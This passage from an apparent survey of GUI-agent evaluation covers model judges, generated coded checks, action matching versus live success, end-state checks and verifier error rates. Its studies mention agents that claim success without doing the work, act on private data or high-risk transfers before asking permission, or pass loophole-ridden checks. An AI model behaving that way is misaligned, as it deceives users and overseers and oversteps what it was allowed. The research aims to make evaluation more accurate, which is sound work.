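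If IRA accidentally undid a correct result and then marked the run as a failure, the coded check would also fail, and IRA would get credit for a correct verdict. The change in labels is large enough to matter, since the number of successful runs differed by 19 and IRA got 26 more verdicts right than DistRL. Saving a copy of the final state and labelling it before the evaluator starts would remove this problem.

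Cui and colleagues had their evaluator judge the same run several times and took a majority vote. To protect important evidence, they prohibited the evaluator from actions that would alter it, such as deleting files or changing settings. Voting improved accuracy under this restriction, probably because most verification only requires looking.

Their results also suggest that using coded checks as labels can make an evaluator look less accurate than it is. On one agent's desktop runs, their evaluator was 83.1% accurate against OSWorld's checks but 92.9% accurate against human labels. The same effect might lower IRA's 86.9%, even if the altered states raise it.

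### Inspecting closed phone apps

IRA's tests were all on desktops, where a command can usually read the relevant file. On a phone with closed apps, the evaluator would lose most of the tools that the GPT models relied on, but it could still open the app and check the screen. In an example from Cui and colleagues, an agent buying a book must search, choose the right book, place the order and pay, whereas the evaluator only has to open the order page. This works even if nobody outside the company that runs the app can read its database.

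For AndroidWorld, Cui and colleagues gave their evaluator earlier screenshots and control of the phone, but no commands or code. It correctly judged 93.1% of one agent's runs and 92.2% of another's. The best judges that couldn't operate the phone were correct on 87.9% and 88.8%. If each agent ran each of the benchmark's 116 tasks once, the differences are about six runs and four runs.

AndroidWorld's apps are fairly simple, and the benchmark can reset them. A commercial app might show the evaluator a login prompt, or an order page that hasn't updated yet. An evaluator that treats missing evidence as failure would then reject a correct run.

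### Having a model write the check in advance

A model can also write a coded check before any agent attempts the task. The check can then evaluate any number of runs without further judgment from a model. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes the check from the task and the initial state of the environment, with no correct solution and no runs to test it on.

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is an evidence header, which lists exactly what evidence the check will have. The coding agent can explore the initial environment, but the check will run later on different evidence. If the check can compare the state before and after the run, that comparison determines the result, regardless of the agent's messages. The coding agent must leave a requirement unchecked if none of the listed evidence could settle it.

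For the alarm task, the header might list the clock app's database before and after the run. The check would then look for an enabled alarm at 18:00 and ignore the agent's claim that it had set one. If only the final screen were available, the check would have to rely on the time and switch shown there.

The second addition is a library of 19,603 domain rules, which the coding agent can search for requirements that the task doesn't state. In one airline task, a customer wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Without the library, a coding agent looked at existing bookings in her fare class, saw no bags, and wrote a check that required zero bags. With the library, the agent found a rule linking the allowance to membership level and correctly required one bag. That rule came from another task in the same benchmark, so the library might not have a rule as useful for a new domain.

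The third is a set of nine authoring principles, which partly make up for having no runs to test the check on. For example, the check must reject a run that did nothing and accept correct results that differ in form. Each comparison should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. After the coding agent finishes, the system tests whether the check runs and, on some benchmarks, whether it rejects the untouched initial state. If there is a problem, the agent can rewrite the check once.

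Zhang and colleagues tested Veritas on six benchmarks, none of which involves operating a GUI. Four have official checks to compare with the generated ones. These four cover customer service conversations (τ²-bench), software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and scientific computing (TB-Science). The table gives Cohen's kappa. Missing verdicts count as errors, and every system uses the same language model.

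| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Veritas did best on all four, but some margins were small. When the researchers repeated two τ²-bench configurations, kappa changed by 0.04 and 0.08 between runs. With GPT-5.6-sol as the underlying model, Veritas did worse than OpenAI's own coding agent on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two.

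The generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 97% of runs that had done nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Giving the coding agent more information could make this worse. On τ²-bench, kappa was 0.79 when the agent had the authoring principles, the header and the rules, 0.56 when it had none of them, and 0.25 when it had only the header and the rules. In that last case, the agent wrote more requirements, and correct runs failed them.

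A GUI benchmark with readable apps could use the same approach to draft its coded checks, and people could then test them on correct runs before use. For closed apps, a generated check would face the same obstacle as a human-written one.

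## Does matching a demonstration predict task completion?

Researchers who train or compare agents on recorded screens usually reason that, because a task is a series of steps, an agent that chooses more steps correctly should complete more tasks. Critics reply that scores for matching the recorded steps measure how well an agent imitates one person. In *SMAN-Bench*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that a high score may only show "a good fit to the preferences encoded in the current benchmark annotations".

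The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. A researcher might use it to learn whether a particular run succeeded, what share of tasks an agent can complete, or which of two agents is better. Matching a demonstration could be a fairly good way to rank agents and still be useless for judging a single run, and the evidence roughly supports this.

### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, describe the verdicts of action matching as "partially verifiable". On a given screen s, there is a set A\*(s) of valid actions, any of which would advance the task. The recording contains only one of them, ã(s). The program's verdict on an action a is

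r(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise.

A verdict of 1 means the action is valid, but a 0 could mean either that the action is wrong or that it is another member of A\*(s) that the demonstrator didn't choose.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents facing a single decision. Their numbers can be applied to the alarm task. Suppose the demonstrator tapped "6" on the new-alarm screen, tapping "PM" first would have worked just as well, and tapping "Cancel" makes the run fail.

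| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taps "6", like the demonstrator | 20% | 40% |
| Taps "PM" | 70% | 10% |
| Taps "Cancel" | 10% | 50% |
| Matching score | 20% | 40% |
| True success rate | 90% | 50% |

Agent 2 has twice the matching score but fails five times as often. Training an agent to match demonstrations could have this effect if it made the agent abandon good alternatives as well as bad ones.

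Even a match doesn't guarantee that the agent acted correctly, because recordings contain errors. Yang and colleagues had a vision-language model compare 500 AndroidControl steps with their written descriptions, and it rejected 102 of the steps for a wrong action type or position. The model may have made mistakes too, but an error rate near 20% would limit the score that even a perfect agent could reach.

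### From step scores to a bound on task success

Yang and colleagues also prove a result that connects the matching score to success in live use. It involves five quantities:

- J is the probability that the agent completes a task when it acts live.
- H is the maximum number of steps in a run.
- M is the matching score, the probability that the agent chooses the demonstrated action, averaged over the recorded screens.
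- η (eta) is the probability that the agent chooses a valid action that nobody demonstrated, averaged over the same screens.
- C measures how far the screens that the agent meets live differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio, for any screen at any step, between how often the agent meets that screen and how often it appears in the recordings.

The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a screen that is missing from the recordings. It then takes four steps:

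1. On the recorded screens, the agent's action is valid with probability M + η, so it is invalid with probability 1 − M − η.
2. The agent may meet the difficult screens more often when it acts live. But no screen is more than C times as common as in the recordings, so the probability of an invalid action at any one step is at most C(1 − M − η).
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. Over H steps, the probability of at least one invalid action is therefore at most H · C · (1 − M − η).
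4. A run can't fail without an invalid action, so the probability of failure, 1 − J, can't exceed this figure either.

Rearranging gives

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η).

For example, suppose that runs last ten steps, the live screens are distributed like the recorded ones (C = 1), and the agent matches the demonstration 90% of the time, chooses another valid action 5% of the time, and chooses an invalid action the remaining 5%. Then J is at least 1 − 10 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The agent makes an average of 0.5 invalid actions per run. In the worst case, each invalid action causes a different run to fail, so half the runs fail.

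If the matching score M drops five percentage points to 0.85, the bound becomes 1 − 10 × 1 × 0.10 = 0 and no longer guarantees anything. Doubling C while keeping M at 0.90 would also reduce the bound to 0.

The example uses a smaller C than the paper's definition would give. Under that definition, C would be at least 10 here, because every live run begins on a first screen but first screens make up only a tenth of the recordings. The example instead compares first screens only with first screens, second screens with second screens, and so on. The paper's bound still holds with this version of C.

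### What the bound leaves open

An agent with a lower bound of zero may still succeed. If errors were independent and any error made the task fail, the agent with M = 0.90 would complete 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its tasks, and the agent with M = 0.85 would complete about 35%. Either could do much better if it noticed and corrected its mistakes. The bound doesn't account for such recoveries, because the proof counts any run with an invalid action as a possible failure.

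For the same reason, the bound can't rank agents. An agent guaranteed a success rate of at least 50% might achieve 55%, while one with no guarantee might achieve 80%. The theorem shows only that the guaranteed minimum rises with M, although Yang and colleagues write that M becomes "predictive" of J when C is limited and η is small or stable.

Researchers also can't calculate the bound from an ordinary offline test. The program that reports M marks every undemonstrated action wrong, so it can't measure η. Live agents also regularly reach screens that nobody recorded, in which case C has no finite value. The theorem is more useful for explaining why a matching score can mislead. Agents may differ in how often they choose valid alternatives, or their own actions may take them to unfamiliar screens.

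### How closely offline and live scores agree

If these are the main problems, the two scores should agree better when training changes an agent only slightly. Yang and colleagues tested this by training 3B and 7B models with and without a KL penalty, which discourages reinforcement learning from moving a model too far from its starting behavior. They saved several versions of each model during training and compared each version's step score on a corrected AndroidControl test set with its success rate on AndroidWorld.

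| | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without it | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, was 0.76 across all the versions. Training rewards rose similarly with and without the penalty, but without it both the offline and live scores eventually got worse.

The result fits the theory, though the evidence for the penalty's effect is weaker than it appears in the table. The reported p-values imply about 14 versions in each group. With so few, a difference as large as the one between 0.89 and 0.63 would arise by chance about 11% of the time even if the versions were independent, and successive versions of one model aren't.

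Agreement is also easier to achieve between versions of the same model than between different agents. Yang and colleagues don't report a correlation across models, but their results for 13 single-model agents give a Spearman correlation of about 0.86. The main exceptions are two of the models they trained. Their 3B model slightly outscored Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the recorded steps, 57.3% to 56.5%, but completed only 25.2% of the AndroidWorld tasks, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 32.2%. The 3B model's training data included AndroidControl demonstrations, which probably helped it more on the recordings than on live tasks. Without the four models they trained, the correlation is about 0.92.

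Another 2026 comparison found weaker agreement. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* lists offline, semi-online and live scores for six models. In the semi-online version, the agent sees its own earlier actions where they matched the demonstration.

| Model | Offline steps matched | Semi-online steps matched | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
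| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

The Spearman correlation with AndroidWorld is 0.66 for the offline scores and 0.77 for the semi-online ones. The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking swapping ranks. With only six models, about 9% of random orderings would agree with the AndroidWorld ranking at least as well as the offline scores do.

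The individual models are more informative than the correlation. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched slightly more offline steps than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking but completed only a quarter as many live tasks. Three models at the top of the table have almost identical live results, but their offline scores differ by nearly nine points. The offline scores separate the three strongest models from the three weakest but misrepresent the differences within each group.

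### When offline tests favour the wrong design

Developers also use offline scores to decide how an agent should work, for example whether it should reason in writing before it acts. In tests with GUIEvalKit, several models matched more steps with their reasoning turned off. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that offline scores are a risky basis for this decision.

One 3B model had learned to reason before acting. When told to answer directly, its step score fell by 0.2 points on recorded web tasks, by 1.3 points on AndroidControl with step descriptions, and by 3.8 points without them. Its success rate on AndroidWorld fell from 25.2% to 18.3%, a loss of more than a quarter. For an earlier version of the model, before reinforcement learning, removing the reasoning raised the score on the recorded web tasks from 32.0% to 37.1% but lowered the AndroidWorld success rate from 13.0% to 8.7%.

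A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps an agent work out what to do after something goes wrong. In an offline test, the agent rarely has to do this, because the next recorded screen puts it back on the demonstrator's route.

In *SMAN-Bench*, Xu and colleagues tested the same agents in two ways on recorded pages from Mobile3M. In the single-path test, an agent had to match every action in one demonstration and always received the correct history. In the multi-path test, the agent's own actions determined its path through the graph of recorded pages, and it succeeded if it reached a suitable final page.

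With GPT-4o as the underlying model, AppAgent-v1 scored higher than MobileAgent-v2 on the simple tasks in the single-path test (18.5% to 13.5%) but lower in the multi-path test (19.8% to 25.5%). Xu and colleagues attribute MobileAgent-v2's multi-path advantage to a mechanism for reflecting on what its last action did, which is of little use when the test corrects every mistake.

Not every agent scored higher when it could choose its own route. Of the 15 combinations of agent and model that Xu and colleagues tested both ways on the simple tasks, nine did better in the multi-path test, five did worse and one scored zero in both. AppAgent-v1 with Qwen-VL-Max fell from 20.5% to 12.6%. The multi-path test doesn't penalize agents for taking another valid route, but they lose the help of starting each step from a correct position. Which effect is larger depends on the agent, so no fixed correction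 would convert one score into the other.

### Recognising a successful run

The strongest evidence against matching concerns its use in deciding whether a live run succeeded. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran four agents on LlamaTouch's 495 tasks, had people judge the results, and compared three automatic detectors with the human verdicts. The first detector required the agent's actions to be identical to the demonstration, the second required them to contain the demonstration as a subsequence, and the third was LlamaTouch's own check for essential states.

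Of the 121 runs that people confirmed as successful, exact matching detected none, subsequence matching detected one, and the essential-state check detected about 79%. All three methods still had an accuracy of about 94% or 95%, because about 94% of all the runs had failed.

Zhang and colleagues report percentages for each agent rather than total counts. The counts below are reconstructed from those percentages and reproduce every accuracy figure in the paper. They imply 1,974 judged runs, six fewer than four full sets of tasks.

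| | Exact matching | Subsequence matching | Essential states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs marked successful | 0 | 3 | 171 |
| Rightly marked successful | 0 | 1 | 96 |
| Wrongly marked successful | 0 | 2 | 75 |
| Successes missed | 121 | 120 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 93.9% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Precision | undefined | 33% | 56% |
| Recall | 0% | 1% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The essential-state check was much better than matching, but 44% of the runs it passed had failed the task. Zhang and colleagues emphasise its 79% recall, which does not measure these false positives.

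Exact matching also gave all four agents 0%, so it couldn't rank them. People found success rates ranging from 1.8% for AutoUI to 14.0% for AutoDroid.

Some of this failure may be due to the strict comparison rather than to agents taking different routes. AutoDroid completed 27% of the tasks that a person had done in four steps or fewer, according to the essential-state check. One would expect at least a few successful runs to repeat demonstrations that short. Zhang and colleagues point out that the clickable area in a recording can be smaller than the real button, so a correct tap can count as a mismatch.

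The experiment also doesn't test the usual offline procedure, which scores each step separately. An agent that never reproduces a whole demonstration can still match 70% of the demonstrated steps. Zhang and colleagues' results rule out whole-sequence matching as a way to detect success in live runs, but they don't show that step scores are useless for comparing agents.

### Live results can be worse or better

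Early phone agents are the best-known examples of good matching scores and poor live performance. In 2024, Chen and colleagues ran four fine-tuned agents on SPA-Bench's 300 single-app tasks, and they completed between 1.0% and 3.7%. Agents built on GPT-4o completed between 26% and 54%. Chen and colleagues contrast the fine-tuned agents' results with the high matching scores in earlier papers, and argue that these agents had learned to produce the right action on fixed screens but couldn't recover from a mistake. They also blame the 14% margin for taps in the *Android in the Wild* rules, because a tap can fall within it and still miss the button on a real phone.

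Unfamiliar apps may also explain part of the gap. Two of the agents Zhang and colleagues tested, AutoUI and CoCo-Agent, had been trained on *Android in the Wild*. By the essential-state check, each completed about 13% of the live tasks taken from that dataset but only 2% of the new tasks. The two agents without this training also did worse on the new tasks, but their success rates fell by only about half to two thirds. Even with perfect matching rules, a matching score on familiar apps would have overestimated AutoUI and CoCo-Agent.

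The opposite also happens. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on popular Chinese apps, first offline against demonstrations that averaged five steps, and then on live phones. To pass a task offline, an agent had to match every step of the demonstration.

| Model | Offline task success | Live task success |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% |
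| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to the agents' freedom to explore and to go back after a mistake. This is probably part of the reason, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The live test had 86 tasks instead of 109, because the researchers left out tasks that might run into login problems. A vision-language model judged the live runs and may have been lenient. The UItron models also had extra reinforcement learning before the live test, so only UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the same model in both.

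*ElderBench* found a larger gap in the same direction, but its two sets of tasks used different apps. An offline success rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate live performance. UItron's offline test still ranked the three models in the right order, although three models are too few to support a general conclusion about ranking.

### What matching is still good for, and how to settle the rest

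Matching is most dependable when a step has only one right answer. Yang and colleagues trained models to find a named element on a screen, which takes one step and has one correct target. As training progressed, scores on two benchmarks of this skill rose together, with a correlation of about 0.98 even without the KL penalty. Both benchmarks use recorded screens, so this doesn't show that the skill carries over to live tasks, but it does suggest that scores on longer tasks are hard to interpret because those tasks are ambiguous.

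For longer tasks, a step score is a reasonable way to track a model through training, find the types of action it gets wrong, and choose which agents to test live. A gap of 15 or 20 points between two agents probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of two or three points doesn't justify claiming that one completes more tasks, particularly if one of them was trained on demonstrations from the same dataset.

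A better experiment would test at least 20 agents of different designs on the same tasks, both offline and live, using the same app versions. None of the agents should have trained on the demonstrations, and people would judge the live runs. People would also review a sample of the mismatched offline steps and decide which of the agents' actions were valid. This would give an estimate of η for each agent, which no existing comparison provides.

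The researchers could then check whether M or M + η better predicts live success. If M + η did much better, the main problem would be that the recordings lack alternative correct routes, and recording more routes or having a model judge each mismatch could fix it. If neither predicted live success well, the problem would be what agents do after they leave the recorded route, and more demonstrations would be unlikely to help.

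## Is the end state enough?

Someone who asks for a 6:00 PM alarm rarely cares how the agent sets it. On one view, a task is done whenever the requested condition holds. On the other view, an instruction can also cover how the agent gets there and what it must leave alone. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges both that a useful solution may take an unforeseen path and that a final state may look correct even though the agent broke a constraint earlier.

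People disagree partly because "end state" can mean either the last screenshot or everything the phone and its apps have stored when the run ends. Many objections to end-state checks apply only to those that rely on the last screenshot.

### Four ways to be misled

The end state can mislead a detector in four kinds of case:

- The instruction prescribes a process. A user might tell the agent to filter phones by brand and then sort them by price. An agent that types the brand into the search box could end on a similar list without touching the filter. Order matters in some of these tasks and not in others. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroidLens*, accept filters for price and brand in either order, but require the agent to check a schedule before notifying anyone about it.
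- The result leaves no trace. If the task is to look up the walking time to a gym, and the agent does so and returns to the home screen, the phone may look the same as before.
- The agent causes a prohibited or unrequested side effect. Asked to request money from everyone who owes a share of a dinner, it might send one person the request twice. A check that looks for a request to each person would pass.
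- The condition held before the run began. If the user already follows an account, an agent told to follow it can pass by doing nothing. An agent that taps the button without reading it will unfollow the account. The instructions for the *AndroidLens* judge count this as a failure, and so would a check of the final state, but a check for the tap would pass it.

The route an agent takes matters in itself only if the user asked for that route or prohibited certain actions along the way. In other cases where the end state isn't enough, the detector has too little evidence about the result.

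### The cheapest mouse

*ProBench* uses the task "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse" to illustrate the problem with checking only the end state. One agent sorts the mice by price before choosing, and another chooses without sorting. Both runs end on a purchase page for a wireless mouse, so a judge that checks only that page passes both.

The benchmark therefore has two types of task. A state-related task, such as checking the balance in Alipay, succeeds if the last screen shows the requested information. A process-related task also depends on steps that the last screen doesn't show. For example, if the task is to find the menu of the highest-rated sushi restaurant in Tokyo, the menu doesn't show whether the agent chose the right restaurant. Judging from the published success rates, there are 149 state-related tasks and 68 process-related ones, spread over 34 Chinese and English apps.

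For process-related tasks, a component called the Process Provider describes the agent's taps in words. It has two methods:

1. The Structure Description Converter finds the smallest clickable element that contains the tap and copies its text and description. If both are empty, it uses the element's internal name, such as `filter_icon`, along with details of the elements inside it.
2. The MLLM-based Summarizer shows a vision-language model the screens before and after the tap, side by side, with the tap marked. The model describes what the tap did, or writes "Invalid click" if nothing changed.

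The judge receives these descriptions and the final screenshot. The converter describes only what the agent tapped, so a tap on "Sort by price" gets the same description whether or not the list reloaded. Unlike MobileAgentBench's event listener, the converter also has to infer the button from the tap's coordinates.

The judge agreed with human verdicts on 96.0% of state-related tasks. On process-related tasks, it agreed on 89.7% with the converter and 94.1% with the summarizer. If the researchers checked one run per task, that is 61 and 64 correct verdicts out of 68, a difference of only three. The main experiments used the converter.

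The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 45.6% of the state-related tasks and 27.9% of the process-related ones. Every other agent that completed any tasks also did worse on the process-related ones. But those tasks may be harder, so the gap doesn't show how often the last screenshot would have misled a judge. Judging the same process-related runs with and without the descriptions would show this, but *ProBench* reports no such comparison.

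Both types also include tasks that prescribe a method and tasks that don't. Four English tasks that tell the agent to filter or sort, such as "Check all subscriptions and sort from A to Z", count as state-related, presumably because the last screen shows the result. Only three of the 23 English process-related tasks give such an instruction. Many of the others depend on a fact the agent has to find along the way, such as which barbershop has the top rating.

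In those tasks, the process matters mainly as evidence of the result. An agent that read every price and bought the cheapest mouse would satisfy the user without sorting. *ProBench* calls sorting a crucial step, and a judge that required it would wrongly fail this agent.

### What happens between milestones

Some benchmarks check milestones, such as A3's essential states, but two runs can reach the same milestones through very different steps. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) examines every step. Its benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps, including TikTok and the map app Amap.

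To build it, they had an agent explore each app and recorded the screens and the actions that connect them as a graph, which people then reviewed. For each task, they selected the part of the graph that contains valid routes to the goal. The agents under test run on physical phones while software records the screen. An evaluator then uses the video to give each step one of four labels:

- "On path" means that the agent followed a valid route.
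- "Stagnation" means that nothing meaningful changed.
- "Deviation" means that the agent left the valid routes or reached a screen missing from the graph.
- "Recovery" means that it returned to a valid route.

Suppose an agent opens the clock app, opens the timer by mistake, returns to the alarms, and sets the 6:00 PM alarm in four more steps. One of its seven steps is a deviation, so its deviation rate is 1/7, or 14%. A check of the stored alarm would pass the run without detecting the detour.

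Zhang and colleagues ran 11 models on every GraceBench task twice, once with a short instruction and once with step-by-step directions. Of the 3,718 runs, 1,294 succeeded, and 51% of the successful runs contained a deviation or a loop. Such detours matter to a software tester measuring an app's performance during the run. For most users, a detour only adds time, unless the agent does damage during it. GraceBench excludes payments, orders and account changes, so the 51% figure is weak evidence of how often detours do harm.

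The comparison of instructions gives some support for judging success by the end state alone. With step-by-step directions, agents completed more of the required transitions (by 3.0 percentage points) and deviated less (by 5.2 points), but they didn't succeed more often. Their success rates were 34.4% with directions and 35.2% without, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.9% of tasks either way, although its coverage of the required transitions fell from 73.9% to 62.6% when it had only the short instruction.

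GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest recovery score. The recovery score is the average over all deviations, each scored as 1 divided by the number of steps the agent took to return, or 0 if it never returned. An agent that rarely deviates may do so only in difficult places, which would lower its score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for this.

The labels agreed fairly well with human experts on 3,487 sampled steps, with a kappa of 0.80 for deviations and 0.77 for recoveries. However, a valid route through an unmapped screen counts as a deviation by definition, so the labels are better suited to diagnosing an agent than to deciding whether it succeeded.

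### Evidence that something happened

*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, an agent that gives a plausible final answer without having done the work. Its agents can operate apps, run commands on the phone and call outside tools such as email. A run passes only if it leaves evidence of its "side effects", which here include the changes the user wanted. The checks look for a sent email with the right recipient, a setting with the expected value, a file or a calendar event. They can also use a log of every tool call and its result.

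The PhoneHarness system passed 75.0% of 124 tasks, compared with 62.1% for the same model without it. In some of the failed runs, the agent made a tool call that had no verified effect on the phone. A log entry for a call is therefore weaker evidence of success than the changed setting or the sent message. Some checks also require a particular tool call, so they could fail an agent that got the same result another way.

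The safety tasks give a stronger reason to record the agent's actions. Li and colleagues wrote 30 and labelled each by whether the agent may complete the task directly, must get confirmation first, or must leave it to the user. If an agent emails a private document before asking permission and the user then agrees, the mailbox holds the same message as if the agent had asked first. Only a record of the order of events distinguishes the two runs. The checks also cover agents that open sensitive data they don't need, which may change nothing on the phone.

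MobileGym, by contrast, counts completing a high-risk task as success. It has 14 such tasks, including large transfers and account deactivation. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 68% of its attempts, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that any agent explicitly refused. A transfer that succeeds under MobileGym's rule could be a violation under a rule that requires confirmation. Which rule is right depends on whether the original request already counts as permission, and a checker can't determine that from the phone's state.

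### The reply from the state side

Supporters of end-state checks can reply that rules about process penalise agents for taking valid routes. SPA-Bench's fixed order of apps has this problem, and rules written by models can be worse. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a model judge for web tasks and found that the generated scoring criteria often included "phantom criteria", requirements the user never stated. Agents lost points for ignoring these requirements even when they had completed the task.

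Rosset and colleagues score the process and the outcome separately. The outcome score depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume, for example, that someone booking a restaurant table doesn't mind which site the agent uses unless they say so. If the agent adds an unrequested warranty to a purchase, the outcome almost always counts as a failure, but the process score loses only some of its points.

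This reply works well for rules the benchmark's designers invented, but not for rules the user had a reason for, such as "Ask Mia before you book". An agent that books first and asks afterwards hasn't done what the user wanted, even if Mia agrees.

The other reply is that comparing the whole state, as OpenApps and MobileGym do, catches side effects without looking at actions. Many coded checks are less thorough. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, distinguishes a task's postcondition (the requested change happened) from its frame condition (nothing else changed). AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps through code. Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks, built from 16 templates, and repeated the last write in each run. In five templates the repeat changed the data, and AppWorld's tests missed the change in two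 of them. One was the dinner task, where the tests passed a run that sent the same payment request twice.

The duplicates were in the saved data, so the tests could have caught them without a record of the agent's actions. When Abrich added a count of new records to the tests for those two templates, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

Monitoring the process can fail too, as it does in WorkArena. While the agent fills in a form, a script watches for changes to fields outside the task. But the script stores its warning in the page, so the warning is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich called the check once after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an unrequested field filled in. Checking after every field caught many of these errors, but still passed all eight runs that filled a text or reference field last. Abrich designed the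 errors after reading the code, so the results show that the check can miss such errors but don't measure how often agents make them.

Researchers can't compare the whole state of the real WeChat or Alipay, so a model judge with explicit prohibitions, like GRADE's, may be the only practical substitute. Even with full access, someone has to recognise which changes are harmful. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a desktop benchmark, an agent can upload a project to GitLab as requested and leak a secret key in one of the project's files. A state comparison would list the uploaded file, but flagging the leak would require knowing that the file contained a secret.

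### Which tasks need which evidence

| Task | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|
| Set an alarm or change a setting | Stored state before and after, including whatever should stay the same |
| Choose the cheapest or highest-rated item | The chosen item and the alternatives available at the time |
| Look something up | The agent's answer and the correct answer at that moment |
| Use a named filter | The filter's final setting if the app keeps it, otherwise the actions |
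| Ask before acting, or stay out of private data | A timed record of actions and messages |
| Reach a condition that may already hold | The initial state |

In a closed shopping app, a screenshot of the list sorted by price is often the best available evidence of what the other items cost, so step descriptions like *ProBench*'s are useful even when the user doesn't care about sorting. The judge should also accept other evidence, such as screenshots that show the agent comparing every price. If a task's success condition may already hold before the agent starts, designers can usually reset the device so that it doesn't. On a live account, the detector needs at least the first screenshot to check whether the condition already held.

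### How common these cases are

Process-related tasks make up 31% of *ProBench*, and *AndroidLens* labels 235 of its 571 tasks as having constraints on operations. These shares are a poor guide to how common such tasks are in real use, because the benchmarks' designers chose the tasks.

Estimates of how many reported successes involve a violation depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Their definition includes errors in what the agent tells the customer. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines unauthorised changes in office work, and its rate falls to 7.6% when only externally visible changes count. Neither study tests agents on phones.

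Better data would come from a random sample of instructions that people gave their own phone agents, collected with their consent. For each run, researchers would save the agent's actions and as much of the phone's state before and after as they could read. The person who gave the instruction would judge the result from the final state alone, then again after seeing the whole run. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts changed, the end state would be misleading in about 2% of runs, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point.

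Researchers could then sort the changed verdicts into the four kinds of case and test whether comparing stored state more fully would have produced the second verdict. If it usually would have, benchmark designers should focus on reading more state. Otherwise, they would need to record what agents do during the task.

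## How often coded checks and model judges are wrong

Shi and colleagues measured the accuracy of their Interactive Reward Agent by comparing its verdicts with those of coded checks, and the highest accuracy they found was 86.9%. Many researchers use this method because a benchmark's checks are already available. It assumes the coded checks are correct, so any disagreement counts as an error by the model judge. Other researchers treat the checks as fallible too. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, by Dong, Ma and colleagues, describes a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline that can go wrong at several stages, including the check itself.

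Several teams tested coded checks in 2026 by having people review the runs. They found that checks reject correct work fairly often. How often checks accept bad work seems to vary much more between benchmarks.

### Correct work among the failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures to see whether each had really failed. The benchmarks were OSWorld; WorkArena; WebArena, which uses copies of sites such as a shop and a forum; VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that depend on images; and AssistantBench, where the agent has to answer questions using the live web.

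GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason for failure.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
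| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In 10.7% of the runs, the agent completed the task but the check marked it as failed. In another 4.7%, the agent failed because the task was impossible as it stood.

The error rates for single benchmarks are rough estimates. WebArena's five errors in 23 runs are compatible with a true error rate from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena had no errors in a sample of 24 failure verdicts, which is encouraging, but if 10% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

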